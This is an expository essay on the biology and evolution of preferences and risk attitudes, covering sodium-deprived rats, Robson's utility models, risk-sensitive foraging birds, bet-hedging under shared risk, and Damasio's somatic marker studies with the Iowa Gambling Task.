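In both cases, an animal's behaviour changes because something good or bad has happened to it. But *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) reports a preference that reversed before the animal had any new experience of the outcome.

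The researchers trained 12 rats with levers that slid out of the wall of a chamber, each with its own sound. One lever always came before a squirt of salt solution through a tube into the rat's mouth. The solution was about three times as salty as seawater, and the rats gaped in disgust. A lever on the opposite wall came before a squirt of sugar solution, and a third lever predicted nothing. The squirts came whether or not the rats pressed anything. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes stayed pressed against the far wall.

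After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone, which together produce the signals of a sodium shortage. Wild animals often run short of sodium, but these rats never had. The next day the levers appeared with no squirts. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats went to it and within seconds began sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pushed it down more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing.

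The rats got the salt again only after this. They licked their paws and stuck out their tongues, as rats do for sugar, about 40 times as much as they had for salt on any previous day. That night they drank about 21 millilitres of a weaker salt solution, compared with less than 3 normally. Some days later, when their sodium had returned to normal, the lever partly repelled them again, although they had not tasted the strong solution in the meantime.

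The rats had learned that the lever goes with a salty taste. If they had stored only a value for the lever, it would have been a bad one, and they would have had to taste salt and find it pleasant to correct it. Their bodily state determined whether a salty taste was worth having. They had never been short of sodium before, so they must have inherited this link rather than learned it.

Robinson and Berridge use a formula for this. Leaving out a term for later events, the lever's pull at a given moment is

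V = r + log κ

where *r* is the value the rat has learned and κ represents the current state of the brain. In the state in which the rat was trained, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the lever keeps its learned value, say −2. If the shortage raises κ to 150, the logarithm is about 5 and the lever's value becomes +3. The formula describes the reversal but doesn't explain much of it. If the same κ applied to every cue, the lever that predicted nothing would have become attractive too. So κ has to depend on what the rat remembers about each lever, and that memory does most of the work. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* gets a similar interaction between taste and need from a simulated learner whose reward depends on its distance from a healthy sodium level.

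How the brain does this is less clear. In other rats, Robinson and Berridge found that the salt lever and the shortage together greatly increased activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation that receives much of the brain's dopamine. But in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, blocking dopamine receptors there did not change salt appetite.

Rats also do not always act on a new need immediately. Robinson and Berridge mention earlier experiments in which rats newly short of sodium had to taste salt in that state before they would perform an action that had previously produced it. In other experiments, however, rats did press a lever more when they associated it with salt. A new need seems to immediately change how strongly a cue attracts rats, but they may have to experience the outcome in that state before they value an action differently.

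The rat's salt appetite, unlike the galactose receptor in *E. coli*, responds to the animal's own condition, but it does so through signals. The treatment included a hormone that mimics one the body makes, and the rats acted on the signals it helped to produce.

### Why not a list of reflexes?

A simpler animal could manage with rules such as "if short of sodium, approach salt". The sea slug relies on something similar. It eats almost anything and would eat its own eggs, but while laying them it releases a hormone that suppresses feeding, so it doesn't have to rate them as bad food.

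In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), the philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that most animals need much more than this for motivation, but he thinks beliefs are different. *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett, 2015) explains that Sterelny starts from simple systems that link one cue to one response, and treats belief-like states as elaborations of them that draw on several cues and can guide many responses. The elaboration is useful because an animal's enemies may deceive it. A cuckoo's egg can look very like a reed warbler's own, so a warbler does better if it also takes into account whether it has started laying or has seen a cuckoo nearby. Thirst signals, by contrast, come from the animal's own body, which gains nothing by misleading it. If an animal's internal signals are reliable, a fixed ranking of drives may be enough, such as escape first, then drinking, then eating.

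Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, replies that the inside of an animal is harder to read than this. Animals can carry parasites, and their own genes can have conflicting interests. Honest signals can also be ambiguous. For example, a salt receptor's response depends partly on how much sodium is already in the body. A person's sense of being too cold combines readings from receptors spread very unevenly over the skin, with about eight cold receptors for each warm one on the nose and almost none on the lips.

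Spurrett's more important argument would hold even if every signal were perfect. An animal that knows exactly how thirsty it is must still decide whether to drink now, at this pool, with a predator nearby. To do that, it has to weigh different kinds of needs and risks against each other. Spurrett uses "preference" for an internal state that does this by representing how valuable an action or outcome is to the animal. A preference in this sense is more than a disposition to choose, which the sea slug also has.

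### Food, water and safety on one scale

Suppose a rat can go to a field, go to a stream or stay in its burrow. The field offers 6 units of food and 2 of danger. The stream offers 1 unit of food, 5 of water and 4 of danger. The burrow offers nothing and is safe. To score each option, the rat multiplies the food by its hunger and the water by its thirst, adds the two, and subtracts the danger multiplied by its fear. Its hunger is always 1, and its thirst and fear are normally 1. Its thirst rises to 2 when it is thirsty and 4 when it is severely thirsty, and its fear rises to 4 when it hears an owl.

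| Condition of the rat | Field | Stream | Burrow | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 2 | 0 | Field |
| Thirsty | 4 | 7 | 0 | Stream |
| Thirsty, owl calling | −2 | −5 | 0 | Burrow |
| Very thirsty, owl calling | −2 | 5 | 0 | Stream |

A rat that always put safety first would stay in its burrow and die of thirst, while one that always put water first would go out for a sip even with an owl overhead. Spurrett says that a fixed order like this misses out on available gains, because no amount of a lower good can outweigh even a tiny amount of a higher one. To weigh goods against each other, the rat needs a common scale. That scale can't be calories, since the scarcest resource is sometimes water and sometimes time. It has to be something more abstract, which economists call utility.

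One could add exceptions to the fixed order, such as ignoring the owl once thirst passes a certain point, but the exceptions multiply. Robson's survey *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001) points out more generally that listing the right choice for every pair of *N* options takes N(N − 1)/2 entries, while scoring each option takes only *N* scores. For 100 options, that is 4,950 entries or 100 scores, although using the scores also requires a mechanism to compare them.

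Spurrett suspects that he and Sterelny disagree less than it appears. If drives vary in strength to reflect both needs and opportunities, then they play the role Spurrett assigns to preferences. That seems right, and it leaves the narrower question of how widely any one scale applies.

Some neuroscientists think orderly choice would be impossible without a common scale. Shizgal and Conover, whom Spurrett quotes, studied rats that chose between sugar solution and electrical stimulation of the brain, and concluded that the brain "must" represent the value of all competing rewards on one dimension. Recordings from monkeys give more direct support. Before a monkey looked at one of two targets, the activity of neurons that control eye movements varied with how much juice each target was likely to bring.

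But a brain might compare amounts of juice on one scale and still have no scale for comparing juice with the danger from owls. Spurrett expects a patchwork, in which an animal may rank its foods finely and yet switch from feeding to fleeing whenever danger passes a threshold, without comparing the two. He thinks the switch can still depend on what the animal would lose by fleeing, since very hungry animals often put up with risks that well-fed ones avoid. Different parts of the brain may also keep separate, rough copies of the same values, and the copies can differ. The salt experiments fit this picture. If the brain kept only one record of salt's value, a sodium shortage should change a rat's approach to a cue and its willingness to work for salt at the same time. In some experiments, it changed only the rat's approach to the cue.

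An observer can assign scores to the options of any animal that chooses consistently, so consistent choices don't show that its brain contains such scores. Spurrett shows that a common scale would be *useful* to an animal whose muscles have many alternative uses in a complicated world. He claims only that selection will favour one where its advantages outweigh its disadvantages and the animal's existing design allows it.

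### What to inherit and what to learn

None of this yet requires learning, since an animal could in principle inherit all its scores and never change them. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), the economist Arthur Robson asks when an animal does better to inherit a score for outcomes and learn the rest. In his model, an individual chooses repeatedly between two options, such as two feeding places. Each gives varying amounts of food, with probabilities the individual doesn't know. The individual inherits a utility function that scores each amount of food by the expected rate of offspring it leads to. Robson proves that a simple rule of thumb based on these scores leads to the evolutionarily best choice whatever the probabilities are, and the individual needs no beliefs about them.

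If the left has been better for thousands of generations, a fixed response such as "feed on the left" can do as well as learning, without the losses from trying both sides. But if the richer side changes at random from one generation to the next, the fixed response is wrong half the time, while the learner loses only what it gives up by trying both. Inherited utilities combined with learning therefore do better where the value of food stays the same but its location keeps changing. Real animals can be good at this kind of learning. Robson's survey describes great tits that chose between two feeding places with unknown chances of success. They gave up some food early on to find out which was better, and came within 5 per cent of the highest possible return.

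Robson also proves the converse, that any rule that does best for every set of probabilities must produce the same choices as this utility function. Because the proof concerns only choices, and not the mechanism behind them, it doesn't show that a brain contains the function. Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, criticises Robson for neglecting other ideas from evolutionary theory, including specialised mental modules and quick rules of thumb that ignore most of the available information. Those alternatives remain possible, since no real animal does best in every possible environment.

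Only offspring count in evolution, but animals also care about food because one life contains thousands of meals and too few births to learn from. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, illustrate the difficulty of learning from births with an example. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B has these probabilities reversed. An individual that tries each option once and then commits to whichever produced more offspring (tossing a coin if they tie) will settle on B a third of the time. Its expected offspring after committing are 14/9, or about 1.56, while an individual born with a preference for A expects 5/3, or about 1.67. If the two types start out equally common, then on these figures alone the second is about twice as common as the first after ten generations.

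Robson compares an inherited utility function with the scoring in Deep Blue, a chess program that could not calculate to the end of a game and so gave points for pieces and positions. Those points can come from analysing many finished games, much as an animal's tastes come from selection over many lifetimes. The comparison somewhat weakens the claim that intelligence needs stakes. In Robson's model the scores have to be accurate, but selection among creatures that lived or died is one way to make them so, and an individual would choose just as well with the same scores from another source.

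### When sweetness stops meaning sugar

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, explain the taste for food by dividing the relevant information between evolution, which has established over a long history that food is good, and the individual, who can see where it is. This works only while that history remains a good guide. Sweetness was a useful proxy for sugar as long as most sweet things contained it, but artificial sweeteners trigger the same receptors and supply almost no energy. Skinner made the same point about reinforcement, which can strengthen the eating of unhealthy food and sexual behaviour unrelated to reproduction. The link between taste and nourishment can disappear in a few decades, much faster than selection can change the receptors.

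Learning can correct some harmful inherited preferences. Garcia's rats inherited a liking for sweetness, and illness overrode it. But learning works best when the harm comes soon after the meal. Diabetes that develops over twenty years of sweet drinks does not put anyone off a particular drink. Learning also relies on proxies. The sweet water in Garcia's experiment was harmless, but the rats associated its taste with nausea caused by X-rays, which their ancestors had never encountered.

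## How foraging birds handle risk

Two feeding places can give the same amount of food on average but differ in how much the amount varies between visits. An animal that cared only about the average would have no reason to prefer either. Many animals do prefer one, which biologists call risk sensitivity, using "risk" to mean variability rather than danger. According to *The emergence of variance-sensitivity with successful decision rules*, the first generation of foraging models assumed that animals maximise their long-term rate of energy intake, which is inconsistent with such a preference.

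In 1980, Thomas Caraco, Steven Martindale and Thomas Whittam published two experiments on seven yellow-eyed juncos, small seed-eating birds. Each bird chose between two perches. One always offered the same number of seeds, while the other sometimes offered many and sometimes none. In the first experiment, five birds could get enough food from the steady perch to meet their energy needs for 24 hours, and all five preferred it. In the second, the steady perch did not offer enough to meet those needs, and all four birds tested preferred the variable one. The two birds that took part in both experiments changed their preference.

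Kacelnik and Bateson (1996), in *Risky Theories*, describe a later test by Caraco and other colleagues in which the steady perch gave four seeds on every visit and the other gave one or seven with equal probability. The researchers varied the birds' needs by changing the temperature, since a small bird burns more energy in the cold. At 19°C the juncos chose the variable perch 37 per cent of the time on average. At 1°C they chose it 60 per cent of the time.

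### Why a starving bird should gamble

David Stephens proposed a simple explanation in 1981. A bird needs a certain amount of food, *R*, by dusk. If it gets less it dies in the night, and getting more brings no further benefit. Suppose that a day spent at one feeding place yields an average of *m* units of food, with a standard deviation of *s* (a measure of how far the total typically falls from the average). The total is the sum of many small meals, so it roughly follows a bell curve. The bird's chance of surviving is then

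P(survival) = Φ((m − R)/s)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its middle. If the bird needs 100 units, its chances are as follows.

| Average food by dusk | Steady place (s = 5) | Variable place (s = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 98% | 69% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 95 | 16% | 40% |

If the average is 110, a bird at the steady place dies only if its total falls two standard deviations below average, which is rare. At the variable place, it dies if its total falls half a standard deviation below average. If the average is 95, the bird survives only if its total is far enough above average, which is more likely at the variable place. So a bird that expects to get enough food should avoid variability, and one that expects to fall short should seek it. Biologists call this the energy-budget rule.

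A well-fed bird should even accept less food on average to avoid variability. It has an 84 per cent chance of surviving at a steady place that averages 105 units, but a 69 per cent chance at a variable place that averages 110.

The bird in this model chooses whichever option is more likely to get it to the threshold, and neither likes nor dislikes risk itself. The same calculation applies to anything with an all-or-nothing target, including a game program that scores only wins and losses.

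John Krebs and colleagues objected in 1983 that birds should hardly ever need to gamble. Under the formula, a bird should choose the variable place only when *m* is below *R*, and even then its chance of surviving is less than 50 per cent. Few birds can face such odds regularly. But Stephens had assumed that the bird makes one choice and keeps to it all day. Alasdair Houston and John McNamara showed that gambling is much less dangerous for a bird that can switch places during the day, because after a run of good luck it can move to the steady place and keep its gains.

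Other changes to the model produce different rules. A shrew can starve at any time, day or night, so it should always prefer steady food if its average supply is more than enough. An animal that can starve during the day and must also build up reserves for the night should gamble only when dusk is close and its reserves are too low. Some insects can turn spare energy into eggs immediately, so they can benefit from gambling when well fed, because it gives them a chance of getting enough energy to breed.

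### How well the energy-budget rule has done

Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed 59 studies of 28 species, including bees, fish, birds, rats and shrews. In 24 of them, the researchers changed how well supplied the animals were, for example by feeding them less or cooling the room. Of the 19 that varied the amount of food, 14 found at least some shift in the direction the rule predicts, but only 8 found a complete switch from a significant preference for steady food to a significant preference for variable food. The few studies that varied the delay before food arrived found no convincing shift.

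These counts probably overstate the support for the rule, because experiments that find no effect are harder to publish. Some failures are also published with an explanation added afterwards. For instance, black-capped chickadees continued to avoid variable food at two very different feeding rates. The researcher calculated that the birds had never been short of energy, so the rule did not predict a switch. He may have been right, but if the birds had switched, he would presumably have counted that as support for the rule.

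Size may explain some of the differences between species. A pigeon can live for a long time at three-quarters of its normal weight, whereas a junco has few reserves. Selection should therefore have favoured the switch more strongly in small birds, and small birds did show it more often. But all the bird studies that varied delays used larger species such as pigeons, jays and starlings. Kacelnik and Bateson could not tell whether those birds failed to switch because of their size or because the experiments varied the delay.

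The junco experiments have weaknesses. In the early ones, the wait after each meal was proportional to the number of seeds the bird had just eaten. This kept the overall feeding rate constant, but it made the waits at the variable perch vary along with the amounts. The temperature experiment removed this problem but gave the birds little time to learn. A junco that chose the steady perch whenever it could would have visited the variable one only 24 times in three days, on trials that offered only that perch. Kacelnik and Bateson calculate that an animal needs about 96 visits to estimate an even chance to within 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. Many of the juncos behaved similarly on all three days, so they seem to have settled on a preference after as few as eight visits. This is a good reason to doubt that the birds were following Stephens's formula, but it doesn't explain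 why they chose the variable perch more often in the cold.

Kacelnik reviewed the field again in 2013, with Claire El Mouden, and reached a harsher conclusion. Most studies had failed to find the switch, even though journals probably favoured successes, and the proportion of failures had increased over time. Kacelnik and El Mouden also argued that nobody should have expected the early experiments to support the rule, because the rule implausibly assumes that the birds know all the probabilities.

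*On the origin of risk sensitivity* (2015) defends a modified version of the rule. In Stephens's model, if the average is 160 units, a bird that chooses the variable place still has a 99.9 per cent chance of survival. Choosing the steady place would save about one bird in a thousand, so selection for that choice would be very weak. The paper's "gradual" rule therefore predicts a switch only in animals close to the survival threshold. The paper reports that this prediction fits both the successful and the failed experiments. The idea is reasonable, but experimenters rarely know where a laboratory bird's threshold lies, so they could explain almost any failure by supposing that the birds were too far from it. For a convincing test, they would have to measure that distance first and predict which birds will switch.

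A bird close to starvation can act on its need for food only if it can detect that need. Kacelnik and Bateson suggest that a species might have evolved to gamble when the air is cold, because cold usually means it will need more energy. Such a bird would gamble in a cold room but might not after missing a meal.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the original rule: when short of energy, some small animals take more risks over how much food they get. It does not show that animals in general do this, or that the ones that do are calculating their chances of survival.

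### How memory can produce an attitude to risk

Kacelnik and Bateson found a stronger pattern, which the energy-budget rule does not explain. Animals usually avoid options that vary in the amount of food, though some are indifferent and a few prefer them. They almost always prefer options that vary in the delay before food. Among studies that did not manipulate the animals' energy budgets, the one apparent exception involved a rat that had to press one lever either 1 time or 99 times for food. The rat could tell which after one press and could then switch to a lever that always required 50, so its many presses on the fixed lever did not show what it preferred. Rats and starlings tested with both kinds of variability avoided variable amounts and preferred variable delays.

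Juan Carlos Reboreda and Kacelnik explained this difference by how animals remember quantities. According to Weber's law, errors in perception and memory grow in proportion to the quantity. An animal that remembers 4 seeds to within about 1 will remember 8 to within about 2. In Reboreda and Kacelnik's model, the animal draws one memory of each option at random and takes the option that looks better.

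Suppose the typical error is 25 per cent. The steady option gives 4 seeds, which the bird remembers as 4 give or take 1. The variable option gives 1 or 7, so half of the bird's memories of it are close to 1 and almost never exceed its memory of the steady option. The other half are 7 give or take 1.75, a spread wide enough that they fall below its memory of the steady option about 7 per cent of the time. The variable option therefore looks better in only 47 per cent of comparisons.

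With delays, the smaller number is better. If the variable option makes the bird wait 5 or 15 seconds and the steady one always takes 10, the same error makes the variable option seem quicker in about 55 per cent of comparisons. The bird remembers the 5-second waits more accurately, so they nearly always seem shorter than the steady wait, while the 15-second waits sometimes seem shorter by mistake. The same memory error therefore produces opposite attitudes to variable amounts and variable delays, without any reference to survival.

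The model doesn't fit all the data. In the starling experiments, the birds' dislike of variable amounts appeared in how quickly they responded and how often they pecked, but not in which option they chose. The model predicts that a starling should find a mixture of 5- and 15-second delays as good as a steady delay of about 8.7 seconds, but for real birds the equivalent steady delay is about 7.5 seconds.

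Kacelnik and Bateson suggest that this second figure comes from how animals learn. An animal associates a signal with food more strongly when the food follows sooner. Suppose each meal strengthens the association by an amount proportional to 1 divided by the delay. Delays of 5 and 15 seconds then contribute 1/5 and 1/15, which average 1/7.5, the same as a steady delay of 7.5 seconds. This also explains why a wait between the signal and the food affects preferences much more than a wait after eating, since the animal updates the association when the food arrives. When Bateson and Kacelnik compared six ways in which starlings might calculate a rate of feeding, the closest match averaged the rates from individual meals and counted only the delay between choice and food.

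Bateson and a colleague used the gaps between prey that starlings found on natural pastures to calculate that birds using this method would get significantly less energy than birds using the long-term rate. Kacelnik and Bateson suggest that selection favoured this kind of learning because it helps animals work out what causes what in many situations, and that the preference for variable delays is a side effect. On this view, selection explains the preference, but not because risk-takers survived better.

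Another experiment with starlings supports this. If animals evolved their preferences in response to risk, unpredictable delays should affect their choices more than delays that vary in a known pattern. The starlings did not distinguish between the two as the theory requires. Kacelnik and Bateson allow, however, that predictable variation may be so rare in nature that birds evolved to treat all variation as unpredictable.

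The two kinds of theory also make opposite predictions about how a bird responds to good luck. According to the energy-budget rule, a bird that has just had a run of large meals from the variable option is better fed and should become more cautious. A bird that learns by association should instead favor the variable option more after such a run. No study had tested these predictions when Kacelnik and Bateson wrote their review.

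Explanations based on memory and learning are incomplete too, because they don't predict that hunger or cold will change an animal's preference from steady to variable food. They also don't easily explain a 1999 experiment in which Andrew Hurly and Michael Oseen offered wild rufous hummingbirds constant, slightly variable and highly variable flowers. The birds preferred the slightly variable ones, which the simple energy-budget rule doesn't predict either. Bateson (2002) argues that explaining foraging decisions requires attention to both psychological mechanisms and the decisions' effects on fitness.

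An animal's attitude to risk is therefore weak evidence that it is responding to what it stands to gain or lose. A computer program whose memory errors followed Weber's law would also tend to avoid variable amounts and seek variable delays, even if nothing could go well or badly for it.

### When everyone shares the same luck

Selection can also favour an attitude to risk when no individual is close to starving. For example, the members of a large lineage might reproduce without mating and then die, each having 3 offspring or 1 with equal probability. The members of a rival lineage might average 1.9 offspring in every generation.

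If each member's luck is independent, good and bad luck cancel out within every generation, and the gambling lineage doubles each time. After 20 generations it has grown by a factor of about 1,050,000, and the steady lineage by a factor of about 376,000. If the weather instead affects all the gamblers alike, each has 3 offspring in a good generation and 1 in a bad one. Ten good generations and ten bad ones then multiply the lineage by about 59,000 (3¹⁰ × 1¹⁰). Its typical growth per generation is the geometric mean of 3 and 1, √(3 × 1) or about 1.73, which is lower than the steady lineage's 1.9.

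The shared gamble still has the higher expected number of descendants. Its growth factor, averaged over every possible sequence of weather, is again about 1,050,000, but most of that comes from a small number of very lucky sequences. The gamblers are ahead of the steady lineage in about a quarter of the possible sequences after 20 generations and about 1 per cent after 200, and given enough time the steady lineage is almost certain to be ahead.

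As Robson and Robalino show, a lineage with *a* or *b* offspring per member has a long-run growth rate of

ln((a + b)/2)

if members' luck is independent, and

(ln a + ln b)/2

if they share it. The second is always smaller unless *a* and *b* are equal. Deaths have the same effect. Suppose that in any year there is a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills 97 per cent of a population. This adds slightly less than 1 per cent to each individual's yearly chance of dying. If the same deaths happened independently, they would reduce the population's growth rate by about 1 percentage point a year, but as shared catastrophes they reduce it by about 3.5 points.

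Organisms can protect their lineages against shared bad luck by having fewer offspring on average in return for less variation between generations, a strategy biologists call bet-hedging. Some desert plants do this by producing seeds that don't all sprout in the same year. Suppose wet and dry years are equally common, a seed that sprouts leaves 4 seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, and a dormant seed always survives. If all the seeds sprout, each leaves 2 seeds on average, but the first dry year wipes out the lineage. If half of them sprout, the number of seeds grows by a factor of 2.5 in a wet year and halves in a dry one. The average falls to 1.5, but the geometric mean is about 1.12, so the lineage grows over time.

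A seed does this without a brain. It also does it for the benefit of its lineage, since a seed that stays dormant in a wet year would have left more offspring by sprouting. An *E. coli* cell that bursts to poison competitors likewise benefits its lineage.

Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, applied this reasoning to preferences. Selection favours the type with the most expected offspring in an unchanging environment, but in a changing one it favours individuals that are less averse to independent risk than to risk they share with everyone else. They may even choose a gamble that gives them worse odds. For example, a shared gamble might offer a 50 per cent chance of 3 offspring and an independent gamble only a 40 per cent chance, with 1 offspring otherwise in both cases. Anyone who cared only about their own number of offspring would take the shared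 gamble, but a lineage that takes the independent one grows by a factor of 1.8 per generation, compared with 1.73.

To choose in this way, an individual must take account of what happens to others. In a model by Philip Curry, which Robson and Robalino discuss, the most successful individuals act as if they wanted many offspring relative to the rest of the population. Heller and Nehama propose that individuals have two utility functions, one for independent gambles and a more cautious one for shared gambles. Sadowski and Sarver (2026), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Updating Risk and Ambiguity Preferences*, use a generalisation of Robson's model to study how preferences should change when new information arrives. They find that evolution favours keeping to earlier plans, even when this makes choices depend on outcomes that can no longer happen.

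*The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) surveys the wider literature, including work on patience and concern for status. The difference between shared and independent risk depends on details of the models. In Robatto and Szentes's *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, births and deaths happen continuously instead of once per generation. If growth compounds continuously, a population that grows at 2 per cent a day for 50 days and then not at all for 50 ends up the same size as one that grows at 1 per cent a day for all 100. Shared variation in the birth rate therefore does no harm in their model. Sudden disasters, which remove part of the population at once, still have a different effect from ordinary variation.

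This result holds only if newborns can reproduce immediately, which human babies can't. When Robson and Samuelson (2019) add ages to the model in *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations*, the difference between shared and independent risk generally returns, but it doesn't always favour independent risk. Under some conditions, shared variation in the fertility of young adults makes a population grow faster, while the same variation in older adults makes it grow more slowly. The mathematics of geometric means still holds, but its implications for a particular species depend on when its members breed and die, and on which risks they share.

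### Shared risk in the laboratory

Robson and Robalino think theory alone cannot settle which model best describes people, and they report an experiment on the question by Ryan Oprea and Robalino. Each participant chose how many boxes to stack, from 0 to 50. A laser then fired at a random height. The participant earned money for every box if the laser missed the stack and nothing if it hit. Someone who cared only about average earnings would stack 25 boxes. When participants played alone, they stacked 19.5 on average.

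In one variation, a participant's choice also set the height of 30 other people's stacks, and all 31 people faced the same laser. The participant's own chances were the same as before, but people chose slightly lower stacks, perhaps because they felt uncomfortable gambling on behalf of others. In a second variation, therefore, participants chose only for themselves and saw the stacks that 30 others had chosen, with one laser for everyone. They were again more cautious than when they played alone.

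Participants might still have been imitating the other stacks. In a third variation, the participant's own stack hung from the ceiling, so the laser tended to hit it when it missed the others. The extra caution disappeared, and people took slightly more risk than when they were alone, although this increase was not statistically significant. So people seem to have been more cautious because they would win or lose together with the others. A simple dislike of inequality probably doesn't explain this, since it would make shared luck more attractive.

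The effect was small. Robson and Robalino summarise each person's attitude to risk by a number *r*, where an amount of money *x* has the value *x* to the power *r*. An *r* of 1 means the person cares only about the average amount of money, and lower values mean more caution. The mean *r* was 0.738 for people playing alone, and it fell by 0.0118 when they also chose for others. For someone with the mean *r*, a drop of that size lowers the best stack by about a fifth of a box. They point out that the drop is similar in size to the difference in caution between men and women.

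The experiment supports Robson's 1996 model over the version in which shared and independent risks are equivalent. It is weaker evidence that human risk attitudes evolved as these models describe. If people had been indifferent to sharing their luck, Robatto and Szentes's model would have fitted the result, and if they had liked sharing it, a model with different effects at different ages might have. The participants were also gambling for money alongside 30 other people, whereas the theory concerns numbers of offspring in a large population. Robson and Robalino suggest that people may have evolved a general rule of avoiding shared risks and apply it even in small groups. People could also learn from experience that misfortune is worse when nobody nearby can help.

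Human caution about ordinary, private risks needs no special evolutionary explanation of this kind. If each additional meal increases a person's expected number of offspring by less than the previous one, selection will favour people who prefer a steady supply of food to a variable one with the same average. But according to Robson and Robalino, Oprea has suggested that experiments on risk aversion may partly measure how hard people find it to combine several possible outcomes into one value, much as the starlings' preferences may come from how they remember and average delays. This difficulty is less likely to explain the difference between playing the laser game alone and playing it with others, because the participant's possible earnings and their probabilities were the same in both.

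## What people without pain or normal emotional signals can still do

The rats, birds and people in these experiments had a full set of inherited signals about what was good or bad for them, so their behaviour can't show how much an intelligent animal would lose without those signals. A few people lack some of them because of a brain injury or a rare mutation, and researchers have studied what these people can still do.

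### Elliot

A man whom researchers call E.V.R. had a brain tumour removed at 35. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) describe him as prudent and responsible at work and in private before the operation. The surgery damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied him and later made him famous under the name Elliot.

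Elliot still did very well on tests. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) reports that he got a perfect score on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which requires working out a sorting rule from the examiner's feedback and noticing when the rule changes. He was also good at estimating and at judging which events had happened more recently or more often, and his short-term memory was normal. When researchers described social problems and ethical dilemmas to him, he solved them about as well as healthy people did.

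Elliot's life still went badly. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) reports that he could no longer plan ahead and often picked friends, business partners and pursuits that were wrong for him. Damasio recounts in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that he lost his job, went bankrupt and divorced twice. He often decided against his own interests and did not learn from the results. Phineas Gage, a railway foreman, reportedly changed in character after an iron rod went through his frontal lobes in 1848, but he is weaker evidence than Elliot because nobody gave him these tests.

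### Somatic markers

In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, Damasio (1996) describes patients with this kind of damage as also being less able to express or feel emotion in situations that would once have moved them. He found no other defect that explained their decisions, so he suggested that the lack of emotion was an important part of the cause. He called this the somatic marker hypothesis; "somatic" comes from the Greek word for body.

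Suppose someone once lent money to a charming acquaintance and never got it back. The loss produced a bodily state, perhaps a racing heart and a tight stomach. In Damasio's account, the ventromedial cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and that kind of state. When another charming acquaintance asks for a loan, the link brings back a version of the state, which marks lending as bad before the person has worked out the odds. Other markers are positive. Markers rule out some options immediately, leaving the person fewer to compare carefully. The person may experience a marker as a gut feeling or not notice it at all.

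Damasio also describes an "as if" loop, in which the brain regions that register bodily changes become active as if the body had changed, even when it has not. He thinks this shortcut evolved later and may now be more common than the route through the body.

Without markers, all the options look about equally good, so the person has to reason through each one, which is slow and may leave out past experience. This would matter a great deal in choosing a business partner but little in a card-sorting test, because the cards have no emotional history for the person sorting them.

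Damasio suspects that the brain first evolved a way of marking options to serve basic survival, and later came to use it for social and intellectual decisions. If so, a somatic marker is another of Campbell's vicarious selectors, one that can lead a person to reject an action while only imagining it. Damasio presents this origin as plausible but does not test it.

He did test whether the patients' bodies responded to emotional events. His group measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. Healthy people, and people with damage elsewhere in the brain, responded to disturbing pictures, such as mutilated bodies, but little or not at all to landscapes. Patients with ventromedial damage did not respond even to the disturbing pictures. They responded normally to loud noises and to taking a deep breath, so their bodies could still produce the response.

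### Four decks of cards

Elliot's problem was obvious in his life but did not appear in any laboratory test, so Bechara and colleagues designed a test for it, now called the Iowa Gambling Task. A player receives $2,000 in play money and turns over cards from any of four decks, trying to make as much profit as possible. Every card wins money, but some also cost money. The player does not know in advance which cards cost money or that the game ends after 100 cards.

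| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

The 44 healthy players tried all the decks, went back to A and B for a while, and then gradually moved to C and D. Nine people with damage to other parts of the brain did just as well, although several had poor memories. Elliot started the same way but kept returning to A and B, as did other patients with similar damage. He did no better when he played again over the following months, whereas healthy players improved with practice. Damasio reports that the patients lost their whole loan and had to borrow more.

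After a large loss, the patients avoided the deck it came from for a while, as healthy players did, but they went back to it sooner. In a reversed version of the game, with immediate penalties and later rewards, the penalties influenced them more than the rewards. Bechara and colleagues concluded that immediate results governed the patients' choices and that future results, good or bad, had little effect.

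The healthy players learned to choose well in the game even though the money was not real. They needed to prefer winning, but they had nothing at stake except perhaps some pride.

*Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996), the next study in the series, compares the skin conductance of seven patients and 12 healthy people during the game. According to Damasio, healthy people began to respond in the few seconds before they took a card from a bad deck. The patients showed no such response beforehand, although they responded normally when they lost money.

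### How much the players knew

In 1997, Bechara's group claimed that healthy players start making good choices before they know which choices are good. The researchers paused the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask players what they knew about it and how they felt. Even when players could not yet say which decks were good, they seemed to prefer those decks and to show a bodily response before choosing from a bad one. If so, bodily signals were guiding them before they consciously understood the game.

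Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the questions were too vague. They asked 20 students to rate each deck, estimate its wins and losses, and name the deck they would pick if they could use only one. They counted a deck as good if it had given that player good results so far, since players knew only their own results. From the first round of questions, most players could identify a good deck, and they identified good decks more reliably than they chose them.

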